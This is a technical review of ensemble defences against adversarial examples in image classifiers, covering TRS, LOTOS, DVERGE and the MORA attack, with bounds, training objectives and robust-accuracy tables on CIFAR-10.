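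The attack fools F with probability at least 1 − α, the two η terms are error rates on clean images, and S is the smallest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any input. c_F and c_G combine each network's losses, gradient lengths and smoothness. In words, if F and G are both accurate and smooth and have similar gradients, an attack that works on F should often work on G too.

This bound is weak, because it is zero or negative even when F and G are identical and every successful attack transfers. In that case, c_F is at least as large as c_G, since c_F is a maximum over inputs and c_G is a minimum of almost the same quantity. The third term is then at least 1 − α, which makes the bound zero or negative. The bound can be positive only if c_G exceeds c_F, which roughly means that G is easier to fool than F.

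The upper bound matters more to a defender:

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on clean data, B is the largest gradient length, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the target class. S is now the largest cosine over all inputs. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive, and it falls as the gradients become less similar, shorter or smoother.

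If two gradients are at an angle θ, any perturbation is at an angle of at least θ/2 to one of them. It therefore has at most cos(θ/2) of the greatest possible effect on that member. This is the factor √((1 + S)/2), by the half-angle formula with S = cos θ. To get the full effect on both members, the attacker needs a perturbation √(2/(1 + S)) times as long, which agrees with the earlier formula. For orthogonal gradients, S is 0 and the factor is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the perturbation must be √2 times as long, as in the two-member case of the √K calculation.

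The proof of the upper bound doesn't require the attacker to compute the perturbation on F, so the bound also covers a white-box attacker who tries to fool both members at once. Transfer tests don't cover this attacker. But the bound doesn't rule out an attack that makes only one member confidently wrong, which can be enough to make an averaged ensemble fail.

The formula also suggests that the angle between gradients matters less than their length. Suppose each average loss is 0.2, ℓ_min is 3, εB is 1 and β is zero. With identical gradients, the bound is 0.4/(3 − 2), or 40%. Orthogonal gradients reduce it to 31%. Keeping the gradients identical but halving their length reduces it to 20%.

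The bound is hard to use for real networks because it depends on the worst values over all inputs. If one network assigns a probability of 1/2 to a wrong class for a single ambiguous image, ℓ_min is at most 0.69. Training also reduces the average cosine over the training images rather than the largest cosine at any input.

### The training loss

TRS adds a penalty for every pair of members to their average cross-entropy. For members F and G and a training image x, the penalty is

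λₐ · |cos(∇ℓ_F, ∇ℓ_G)| + λ_b · max( ‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖ )

where the maximum covers all images x̂ within an L∞ distance δ of x. The first term resembles GAL, but the absolute value makes orthogonal gradients the ideal. The researchers wanted to avoid opposite gradients because they mean that the members contradict each other.

The second term penalizes the steepest slope near the image. To find it, TRS runs six steps of PGD for each batch, with a radius δ that grows during training. These steps make training slow. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 139 for GAL and 33 for ADP. The full 200 passes for TRS take about three days.

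The researchers call this the smoothness term, but it limits the length of the gradient, while β measures how fast the gradient changes. They argue that for common networks, shorter gradients also mean a smaller β. More directly, if no gradient within the attacker's reach is longer than g, a perturbation of L2 length r can raise a member's loss by at most g·r. A smaller g would therefore make even a single network harder to fool.

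### What orthogonal gradients achieve alone

To test whether both terms are necessary, the researchers trained one ensemble with only the cosine term, and another with the cosine term and a plain penalty on the gradient's length at the training image itself. They compared these with full TRS and earlier methods. AdaBoost, which trains members one after another and gives more accurate members more weight, is the ensemble with no special defence. All the ensembles used ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10. PGD took 50 steps of ε/5 from five random starts, which is a much stronger attack than the first tests of ADP used. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

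| Ensemble | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 28.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| ADP | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Orthogonal gradients only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Orthogonal gradients, plain penalty | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

Training for orthogonal gradients alone doubled AdaBoost's accuracy under FGSM, the one-step fast gradient sign method, to 56.1% at a perturbation budget of 0.02. Under PGD, the same ensemble misclassified every image at a budget of 0.01. Any perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so adversarial examples existed within the FGSM budget for the 56.1% of images on which FGSM failed.

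The gap shows that the gradient at the original image, the only one FGSM uses, was a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same pattern in a single network trained on one-step adversarial examples. The cosine term could easily curve the loss in a similar way, since it applies only at the training images. Training can reduce this term by changing a network's gradients there while barely moving its decision boundary. The researchers plotted the decision boundaries of a GAL ensemble and found them very irregular, which fits this explanation.

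Testing with FGSM alone would have identified the wrong ensemble as the most robust. Under FGSM, ADP scored highest of the six ensembles, and the ensemble with only orthogonal gradients came second, ahead of TRS. Under PGD at 0.01, TRS is far ahead and the ensemble with only orthogonal gradients is last, below even AdaBoost.

GAL did better than the cosine term alone, with 8.3% against 0.0%, although both train the members to have different gradients. The two training methods differ in several other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. GAL's training on noisy images may explain part of the difference, because it encourages a network to give the same answer when an image changes slightly.

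The plain penalty on gradient length raised accuracy at ε = 0.01 to 15.7%, and penalizing the steepest slope in the neighbourhood raised it to 50.5%. Longer attacks barely changed the TRS result. After 1,000 steps of PGD, TRS kept 50.2% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 14.5% at ε = 0.02, while ADP fell from 9.0% to 2.9% at ε = 0.01. Transfer attacks at ε = 0.02 left TRS with 76.1% accuracy, so the white-box attack was much stronger, as a white-box attack should be. Neither check shows the warning signs seen with saliency diversification.

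TRS is still only modestly robust. At ε = 0.02, about two thirds of the usual budget, it classified only 15.1% of the images correctly under PGD. Its clean accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble, 91.6% for ADP and 88.3% for GAL.

### Diversity or smoothness?

Adding the smoothness term to the cosine term raised accuracy from zero to 50.5%, but this doesn't show that the cosine term contributes anything. Testing that requires an ensemble trained with the smoothness term alone. If it did about as well as TRS, the robustness would come mainly from members that are individually hard to fool. If it failed as badly as the ensemble trained with the cosine term alone, the robustness would depend on both terms.

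An appendix to *TRS* reports this control. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

| Training penalty | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | MNIST, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine term only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness term only | 13.8 | 80.7 |
| Both (TRS) | 15.1 | 85.1 |

The smoothness term alone achieves more than nine tenths of the TRS result on both datasets. The cosine term adds 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on MNIST. Repeating PGD with different random starts changed the CIFAR-10 score by at most one point, so randomness in the attack probably doesn't explain the 1.3-point gain. Randomness in training still could, because the researchers don't report repeated training runs for this comparison.

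The TRS paper concludes that both terms are important, though smoothness contributes more. Its best evidence for the cosine term is that adding it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the C&W attack from 43.0% to 58.1%. C&W has no fixed perturbation budget, so that result is harder to interpret than the PGD scores.

Diversity may still help, despite the control's result. The three smooth members began with different random weights, and networks often have nearly orthogonal gradients without special training, so the cosine term may have had little similarity left to remove. A single network trained with the same smoothness penalty would show how much the ensemble contributes, but the paper doesn't report one.

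Their experiment with adversarial training also suggests that the members' own robustness matters most. They adversarially trained three networks at a budget of 0.03, with and without the TRS penalties. Of the CIFAR-10 images that each ensemble classified correctly when clean, 76.1% were still classified correctly under PGD at ε = 0.02 without TRS, and 76.6% with it. At ε = 0.01, the figures were 88.4% and 90.7%. With TRS but no adversarial training, the figure at ε = 0.02 was only about 17%.

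### Smooth members can share more weaknesses

Later work found that smoothness does not always reduce transfer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and limited how much each layer could stretch its input. This lowers an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Tighter limits made the individual members more robust, but also made adversarial examples that fooled one member more likely to fool another.

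The apparent conflict with TRS comes largely from different definitions of transfer. TRS uses the probability that a perturbation fools both networks, which falls when the first network becomes harder to fool, even if the two share every remaining weakness. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measure how often perturbations that fool the first network also fool the second. Smoothness can therefore make successful attacks rarer while reducing the diversity an ensemble needs, because the attacks that do fool one member more often fool the others.

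They support their finding with a proof that the two networks' average losses on the same attacked images can differ by at most 2Lε more than on clean images, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The proof is correct but doesn't imply more transfer. With a small L, the losses may be close because the attack has fooled neither network. The measured increase in transfer is better evidence.

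Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, reached a compatible conclusion from the attacker's side. They adversarially trained the network that a transfer attacker uses to compute perturbations. Training it on small perturbations made the attacker's perturbations transfer better, while training it on large ones made them transfer worse. They explain this as a trade-off in which adversarial training makes the network smoother, which helps transfer, but makes its gradients less similar to the target's, which hinders it. They also replaced the global β in the lower bound with the curvature of the loss at actual data points, which researchers can estimate.

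If smooth members share weaknesses, adding more of them should help little. In tests by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, a single network with limited layers kept 26.2% accuracy under transfer attacks, an ensemble of three such networks kept 26.4%, and an ensemble of nine kept 27.5%. Their method, LOTOS, also trains corresponding layers of different members to respond to different directions. It kept 32.2% accuracy with three members and 45.1% with nine, so diversity helped a lot when the members were smooth.

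Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also retrained TRS with ResNet-18 members and default settings. It scored 30.8% under transfer attacks, hardly more than the 30.3% of an ordinary ensemble. Its clean accuracy was 94.4%, far above the original 86.7%, which suggests that the smoothness penalty had much less effect on these larger networks. Combining TRS with LOTOS raised the score to 41.5%. They used white-box attacks only on individual members, to measure transfer between them, so it is unknown how much of LOTOS's gain would remain if an attacker used the gradients of all nine members at once.

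## Members trained on one another's weaknesses: DVERGE

GAL and TRS try to limit transfer between members indirectly, through the members' gradients. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does so directly, by training each member on perturbed images that exploit the other members' weaknesses. Adversarial examples then almost stop transferring between members, so DVERGE is a good test of how much low transfer helps against an attacker who can differentiate through every member.

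### Non-robust features

The method builds on an explanation of adversarial examples from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class on average over the images:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

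It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose dog pictures contain a faint pattern that raises or lowers each pixel value by 0.01, and cat pictures contain the same pattern reversed. A network that adds up the pattern over 3,072 values can separate the two classes well, but an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can turn a dog's pattern into a cat's. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use this pattern as readily as ears or a tail.

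To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image with that class and trained a new network on the results. Every label looked wrong to a person. In one version, all images of the same true class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". Anything the new network learned from visible shapes would then mislead it on real images, yet it classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The figure was 63.3% when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 95.3% with the original training data. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real images.

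This also suggests why attacks transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features fools many of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues mention perturbations that were built not to transfer, and a new network could learn little from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since truly useful features should also support learning good representations. A defence that removes only the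 weaknesses shared by an ensemble's members leaves adversarial bugs in place, and a white-box attacker can exploit those too.

### The training method

Suppose that x is a picture of a dog and xₛ, the source image, is a picture of a ship. DVERGE looks for an image that stays close to the ship but looks like the dog to one hidden layer of member i:

x′ᵢ = the z that minimizes ‖fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x)‖², subject to ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

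Here fᵢ is the layer's output before its activation function. A person still sees a ship, but member i will probably classify the image as a dog, because its layer responds much as it would to the dog image. Yang and colleagues call this process feature distillation and run it with ten steps of PGD with momentum.

If member j also answers "dog" to this image, the two members share a weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore measure diversity as member j's loss on x′ᵢ when the label is "dog", averaged with the same loss for the members in reverse. They could not simply maximize this measure, because it has no upper limit and training might diverge. Instead, they train the other members to give the source image's class, yₛ, which here is "ship". Member i minimizes

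Σ Lᵢ( x′ⱼ, yₛ ), summed over all members j other than i

There is no separate term for clean images, because x′ⱼ is close to the clean ship picture and learning one helps with the other.

The full procedure starts from members that have already learned the clean data, and then runs as follows:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, choose one layer at random.
2. For each batch of images, draw a second batch at random as source images.
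3. Distil a set of perturbed images from each member.
4. Update each member once, using the sets distilled from all the others.

The next batch uses the updated members, so its perturbed images reflect their current weaknesses. The method of Tramèr and colleagues instead took its examples from fixed networks. Training three members took 10.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with one hour for an ordinary ensemble and 11.5 for adversarial training.

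### From low transfer to a white-box attack

Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 and averaged the members' probabilities. To measure transfer, they ran PGD on one member at ε = 0.03 and tested the resulting examples on another, using images that every member had classified correctly. With three members, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one DVERGE member also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% between ADP members. Two of the three GAL members were so alike that more than 80% transferred from one to the other.

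They then attacked the whole ensemble. The transfer attacker computed perturbations on separately trained ordinary ensembles, using several attacks, two loss functions and three random starts for PGD. This gave 30 perturbed versions of each image, and an image counted as correct only if the defence classified all 30 correctly. A better-informed transfer attacker trained separate DVERGE ensembles and used those instead. The white-box attacker ran 50 PGD steps of size ε/5 from each of five random starts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images.

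| Members | Clean | Transfer from ordinary ensembles, ε = 0.03 | Transfer from DVERGE ensembles, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 26.7 | 47.7 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 10.7 |

With a budget of 0.03 for both attackers, an eight-member ensemble scores 65.0% against the first transfer attacker and 10.7% against the white-box attacker. A three-member ensemble scores 51.0% and 2.2%. The gap between transfer and white-box results is easy to overlook because several comparisons in the supplement put transfer results at 0.03 beside white-box results at 0.01, a third of the budget.

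The three-member ensemble shows most clearly why low transfer between members is weak evidence of robustness to white-box attacks. A perturbation computed on one member almost never fooled another, yet nearly every image had some perturbation of the same size that fooled the ensemble.

Even the transfer score depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knew the training method, but had not seen any weights, cut the eight-member ensemble's score from 65.0% to 32.0%. DVERGE starts from ordinary networks, so its first perturbed images exploit those networks' weaknesses, and its members probably learn to resist such attacks best.

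DVERGE still resists white-box attacks much better than an ordinary ensemble. Eight ordinary members kept 2.8% accuracy at ε = 0.01, compared with 56.5% for DVERGE. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered DVERGE's scores by at most 1.2 percentage points. The white-box attack also did far more damage than the transferred ones, as expected if gradients are not masked. ADP with eight members showed the reverse at ε = 0.02, with 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack and 0.4% under transfer, and Yang and colleagues suspected masked gradients. Using the same PGD settings, *TRS* reports 37.1% for DVERGE at ε = 0.01, almost exactly the original three-member figure, and 50.5% for its own method.

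The scores also rise with the number of members at about the rate the linear calculation predicts. Eight members with orthogonal gradients should withstand a budget √(8/3), or 1.63, times as large as three members. Three DVERGE members scored 37.4% at ε = 0.01, and linear interpolation between the eight-member scores at 0.01 and 0.02 gives about 37% at 0.0163. At that rate, keeping 37% at ε = 0.03 would take 27 members, if training could make that many differ.

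The close match is partly luck. The three-member ensemble used a different training ε, and each member of the eight-member ensemble learned from seven others instead of two. Yu, Gao and Xu's attack in *MORA* also lowers the three-member score much more than the eight-member one.

### A larger training ε

The ε in feature distillation limits the perturbations used in training, not the attacker's. Yang and colleagues used 0.07 for ensembles of three and 0.05 for ensembles of five and eight, well above the usual attack budget of about 0.03. A larger ε lets the distilled image match the dog's features more closely. When images distilled from one ordinary network were given to another, raising ε from 0.03 to 0.07 increased the second network's loss from 1.7 to 4.7, which gives training more to correct.

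The supplement reports how this choice affects the ensemble. Accuracy is again in per cent.

| Members | Training ε | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 92.9 | 4.2 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 92.7 | 26.6 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 91.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 92.3 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 91.5 | 57.2 | 48.9 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 91.3 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
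| 8 | 0.05 | 91.1 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 89.2 | 71.3 | 52.4 |

A larger training ε always improves accuracy under transfer attack and lowers clean accuracy, but with five and eight members, white-box accuracy peaks at ε = 0.05 and then falls. For five members, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.07 increases accuracy under transfer attack by 9.3 percentage points and reduces it under white-box attack by 6.6. Tuning the defence on transfer attacks alone would therefore have led to a worse setting against a white-box attacker.

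Yang and colleagues suspect that some pairs of members remain similar. In the five-member ensemble trained at 0.07, 79% of the adversarial examples computed on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those computed on the fourth fooled the second. They left the cause to future work, noting that white-box robustness was not DVERGE's main focus.

### Diversity or adversarial training?

DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples that target other members. *TRS* and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) both describe DVERGE's objective as a form of adversarial training. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *DVERGE* (2020), a reviewer asked for a comparison with simple adversarial training of an ensemble. If training on these examples makes each member harder to fool on its own, differences between members may explain little of the white-box gain.

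Yang and colleagues answer that adversarial training attacks a network's own current weaknesses, so the network can succeed only by giving up non-robust features. A DVERGE member can also succeed by relying on non-robust features that the other members don't use. The clean accuracies support this distinction, with 91.1% for eight DVERGE members and 79.4% for eight adversarially trained ones. Earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues also supports it, since training their network on other networks' one-step adversarial examples did little to protect it from iterated white-box attacks.

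Another experiment in the supplement suggests that diversity is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues trained three-member ensembles that always distilled from the same layer instead of a randomly chosen one. Using a late layer (the 19th or 20th) gave lower transfer between members, while using an earlier one (the 7th or 13th) made each member noticeably more robust on its own. Under white-box attack at ε = 0.01, the late-layer ensembles scored 31.0% and 33.5%, the earlier-layer ensembles scored 39.3% and 36.5%, and choosing layers at random gave 37.4%.

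Less transfer thus went with less white-box robustness. Yang and colleagues were surprised that the members were individually robust, but they attribute the earlier layers' better results to this robustness. Similarly, in the control experiment for TRS, penalizing steep losses achieved most of the gain without any term for diversity.

A cleaner test would train several DVERGE ensembles separately and build a new one from one member of each, so that its members had the same kind of training but not against one another. If the mixed ensemble resisted white-box attacks as well as the originals, the gain would come from the perturbed training images themselves, whereas a worse result would point to the coordination between members. The original experiments don't include this comparison.

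### Adding adversarial training

To improve white-box robustness, Yang and colleagues added a second term to each member's loss, so that the member also learned from adversarial examples generated against itself. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of five-member ensembles.

| Training | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 55.0 | 47.7 | 5.2 |
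| Adversarial training | 78.6 | 73.8 | 69.6 | 48.5 |
| Both | 83.4 | 76.6 | 73.2 | 42.2 |

At ε = 0.03, adding adversarial training to DVERGE raises white-box accuracy from 5.2% to 42.2%, but adversarial training alone reaches 48.5%. The combination has higher clean accuracy and does better against transfer attacks and small white-box perturbations, so adding DVERGE to adversarial training lowers accuracy only under larger white-box perturbations. The two methods aren't perfectly comparable, because adversarial training alone used examples computed on the whole ensemble, while the combined method computed them on each member separately.

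Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the networks' limited capacity. If a member uses more of its capacity for diverse non-robust features, it has less left for robust ones. Consistent with this explanation, when they halved the weight of the DVERGE term in an eight-member ensemble, clean accuracy fell and robustness to large perturbations rose.

The DVERGE paper says in its broader impact statement that the method depends on adversarial training to defend against white-box attacks. It adds that keeping the weights private may not be enough, because earlier research had extracted knowledge of a model's internals through queries alone.

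## A re-test of four ensembles with an attack that reweights members: MORA

Most white-box tests of ADP, TRS and DVERGE differentiated the ensemble's combined output, as if it came from one large network. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) suspected that this overrates ensembles. Their attack, MORA (model-reweighing attack), also uses each member's own output and reweights the members at every step. They re-tested ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE with it and found that standard tests had overstated accuracy by between less than one and 41 percentage points. The size of the overstatement depended on both how the members were trained and how the ensemble combined them.

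### Two obstacles in the combined loss

One obstacle is saturation, where a nearly certain member adds almost nothing to the gradient of the averaged probabilities. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read marks on ballots, found trained classifiers that often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Some of these networks returned zero gradients until the attack switched to a loss based on differences between logits.

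The other obstacle is that training for diversity can make the members' gradients conflict. An attack that follows the sum of these gradients may fool most members and still leave the ensemble's answer correct, even though another perturbation would have changed it by fooling only a few. Yu, Gao and Xu cite ADP as a defence that separates gradients, but ADP's objective contains no gradients and only makes the members' wrong-class predictions differ. Their explanation fits GAL and TRS better.

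*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) compared AutoAttack, run on the ensemble's combined output, with an attack that has a separate objective for each member. On four networks of different designs, AutoAttack found a single perturbation that fooled all four for 30.7% of images, while the attack with separate objectives did so for 38.0%. With four networks of the same design, the gap was about 4 points. These figures are not robust accuracies, because an ensemble's answer can change without every member being fooled, but AutoAttack clearly missed perturbations that would have fooled more members.

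### Weighting members by their effect on the ensemble

MORA gives more weight to a member if fooling it would do more to change the ensemble's answer. Let kᵢ be the margin of member i, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Let k be the same difference in the ensemble's combined output, so the attack succeeds when k falls below zero. The weight of member i is the sensitivity of the ensemble's margin to the member's margin:

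βᵢ = ∂k/∂kᵢ

Suppose n members average their probabilities, and member i gives probability p to the correct class and q to its strongest rival. If the rival's logit rises slightly and the other logits stay fixed, q rises at the rate q(1 − q) and p falls at the rate pq. The difference p − q therefore shrinks at the rate q(1 − q) + pq, and since the member supplies 1/n of the average,

βᵢ = q(1 + p − q)/n

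MORA uses this weight only while the member is still right, and sets it to zero once the member is wrong.

For a majority vote, the attack replaces each vote with a softmax of the member's logits divided by 0.1. The resulting probabilities are close to 0 or 1, like votes, but still have a gradient. The weight has the same form, with an extra factor of 10. If the ensemble averages logits, its margin is equally sensitive to every member, so the weights only determine which members the attack includes.

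With two classes, q is 1 − p and the weight is 2p(1 − p)/n. The ordinary gradient already multiplies each member's contribution by p(1 − p), so the weight alone doesn't help with a saturated member. What helps is the way MORA uses it:

L = CE( λ·N(β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ) + (1 − λ)·N(z), y )

Here CE is the softmax cross-entropy loss, zᵢ is the logit vector of member i, z is the ensemble's output and λ is a number between 0 and 1. N divides a vector by its margin, so a tiny weighted sum becomes as large as any other. The attack treats the weights and this divisor as constants when it computes the gradient.

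The rest of MORA comes from earlier attacks. It uses momentum and a step size that starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero along a cosine curve, and it stops as soon as the ensemble is wrong. Yu, Gao and Xu ran 100 steps with each of five values of λ from 0 to 1. The full version then runs 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 1,400 steps.

### An example with one saturated member

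Suppose the image is a single number x, which starts at 0 and can be moved by the attacker anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01. Three members average their probabilities over two classes. Member A's margin is 20 − 8000x, and members B and C each have a margin of 0.4 + 60x. A is saturated, but it is the easiest to fool because its margin reaches zero at x = 0.0025, a quarter of the way to the limit. B and C have low confidence in the image's class, and they misclassify it only if x moves in the opposite direction, below about −0.0067. The table gives the probability of the correct class.

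| x | Member A | Members B and C | Average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (PGD ends here) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.63 | right |
| 0 (original image) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 | right |
| 0.00375 (MORA ends here) | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.43 | wrong |

At x = 0, the factor p(1 − p) for member A is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Even with a slope of 8000, A adds less than 0.00002 to the slope of the summed probabilities, while B and C together add about 29 in the other direction. PGD therefore moves left until it reaches −0.01. B and C misclassify the input there, but A is confident enough that the ensemble still classifies it correctly.

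MORA also starts by moving left, because A's weight is about a hundred million times smaller than B's. With the published step sizes and momentum and λ = 0.5, its first step ends at −0.0075, where B and C are just wrong. Their weights drop to zero, which leaves A alone in the weighted sum, and dividing by the margin cancels A's tiny weight. The next step goes right and ends at 0.00375. A is now almost certain of the wrong class, and the ensemble is wrong although B and C are both right. (In one dimension, PGD would also find this error from a few random starting points, but random starts rarely land so well among 3,072 pixel values.)

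The attack's outcome depends on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. If the three members voted, the ensemble would already misclassify the point where PGD stopped. If they averaged logits, A's slope of 8000 would dominate from the start, and PGD would go straight to the right.

Rescaling can't recover a weight that the computer has rounded to zero. In their 2025 analysis of rounding errors, Yu and colleagues calculate that 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻ᵗ to zero once t exceeds about 103. A member whose margin is larger than that gets a MORA weight of exactly zero. The softened vote multiplies logits by ten, so a margin of just over 10 is enough there.

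### Results at ε = 0.01

Yu, Gao and Xu tested ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. They used existing trained networks for ADP, GAL and DVERGE, but trained TRS themselves with its official code because no trained networks were available. They applied all three combination rules to each ensemble. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. They took the starting figures from earlier work or reproduced them, and the MORA figures come from the full 1,400-step version.

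| Defence | Members | Starting figure, averaged probabilities | AutoAttack, averaged probabilities | MORA, averaged probabilities | MORA, majority vote | MORA, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 29.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ADP | 5 | 25.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ADP | 8 | 20.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| GAL | 3 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GAL | 5 | 41.4 | 23.9 | 16.1 | 12.3 | 19.4 |
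| GAL | 8 | 56.3 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 47.4 | 30.6 | 25.3 | 22.9 | 36.8 |
| DVERGE | 5 | 55.7 | 43.3 | 39.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 60.5 |
| TRS | 3 | 19.7 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| TRS | 5 | 23.2 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 15.8 |
| TRS | 8 | 23.6 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 10.7 | 18.2 |

ADP has almost no robustness under any rule, which agrees with the earlier re-test by Tramèr and colleagues. AutoAttack alone removed most of its apparent accuracy. AutoAttack fell furthest short of MORA on GAL. With eight members and averaged probabilities, it left 37.5% accuracy, ten points more than MORA did, although standard AutoAttack can take about 4,900 iterations. Plain PGD with five random starts and 500 steps left 53.4%, almost the starting figure.

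DVERGE held up best. Its eight-member ensemble lost only four points, scoring between 55.6% and 59.1% under PGD, AutoAttack and MORA. Measured from Yang and colleagues' own white-box scores, MORA removed about 12, 8 and 1 points for three, five and eight members, so the 22-point loss shown in the re-test for the three-member ensemble exaggerates the correction. Oddly, Yu, Gao and Xu's PGD left that ensemble at 44.5%, while Yang and colleagues' shorter PGD had left it at 37.4%. Yu, Gao and Xu's PGD results may therefore make standard attacks look weaker than they are.

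The scores under MORA rise with the number of members for all four defences. ADP's starting scores, measured with weaker attacks, fell from 29.1% to 20.2% as members were added, so those attacks gave the wrong trend.

MORA was also fast. With averaged probabilities, it needed 7 steps on three-member DVERGE, 10 on eight-member DVERGE and 31 on eight-member GAL to lower accuracy more than 500 steps of PGD, C&W or either of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. A variant of MORA without the member weights was quicker at first but made little progress after about ten steps. This fits the example, in which the weights begin to matter only after some members are wrong. But reweighting explains only part of MORA's success. In Yu, Gao and Xu's tests of each component, using the members' logits and better step sizes often lowered accuracy more than the weights did.

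### Why the combination rule mattered so much

When the ensembles averaged logits, AutoAttack came within one percentage point of MORA on all 12. The gap reached 10 points with averaged probabilities and 11 with a majority vote. The members and their gradients were the same under all three rules, so diversity alone can't explain AutoAttack's failures. It missed adversarial examples mainly when the members' logits went through a softmax or a vote before the loss was computed.

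Averaging logits also made the starting figures much more accurate. For ADP, DVERGE and TRS, they were at most 3.7 points too high, compared with up to 29 for averaged probabilities and 41 for a vote, but GAL's were still off by 15 to 25 points. Eight-member GAL with averaged logits kept 53.7% accuracy under plain PGD and 30.9% under AutoAttack. A plausible cause is that the members' gradients cancelled out, since GAL directly trains them to point in different directions, but AutoAttack differs from PGD in too many ways to be certain.

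A defender who relied on the standard tests could easily have picked the wrong rule for combining the members' outputs. In those tests, an ensemble of three DVERGE members had 47.4% accuracy with averaged probabilities and 38.3% with averaged logits. Under MORA, accuracy fell to 25.3% with averaged probabilities and 36.8% with averaged logits. Averaged logits kept the highest accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the two exceptions were ensembles with less than 1% accuracy under every rule.

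Majority voting was the weakest rule in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including every one in which the ensemble had much robustness to lose. Yu, Gao and Xu found this surprising, because an attacker has to fool at least half of the members to defeat a vote. MORA could defeat eight members that averaged probabilities by fooling three of them, and eight that averaged logits by fooling two. Fooling a minority can be enough under averaging because one confidently wrong member can outweigh two less confident ones, as in the example. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) calls such an outlier a single point of failure for both kinds of average.

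However, the number of members an attacker has to fool is a poor measure of the perturbation needed. The linear calculation for orthogonal gradients had already predicted MORA's finding that a smaller perturbation defeats a vote than defeats averaged logits. To defeat a vote, the attacker can push the five easiest members just past their boundaries and ignore the rest. With averaged logits, two members can outweigh the other six, but driving them that far may take a larger perturbation.

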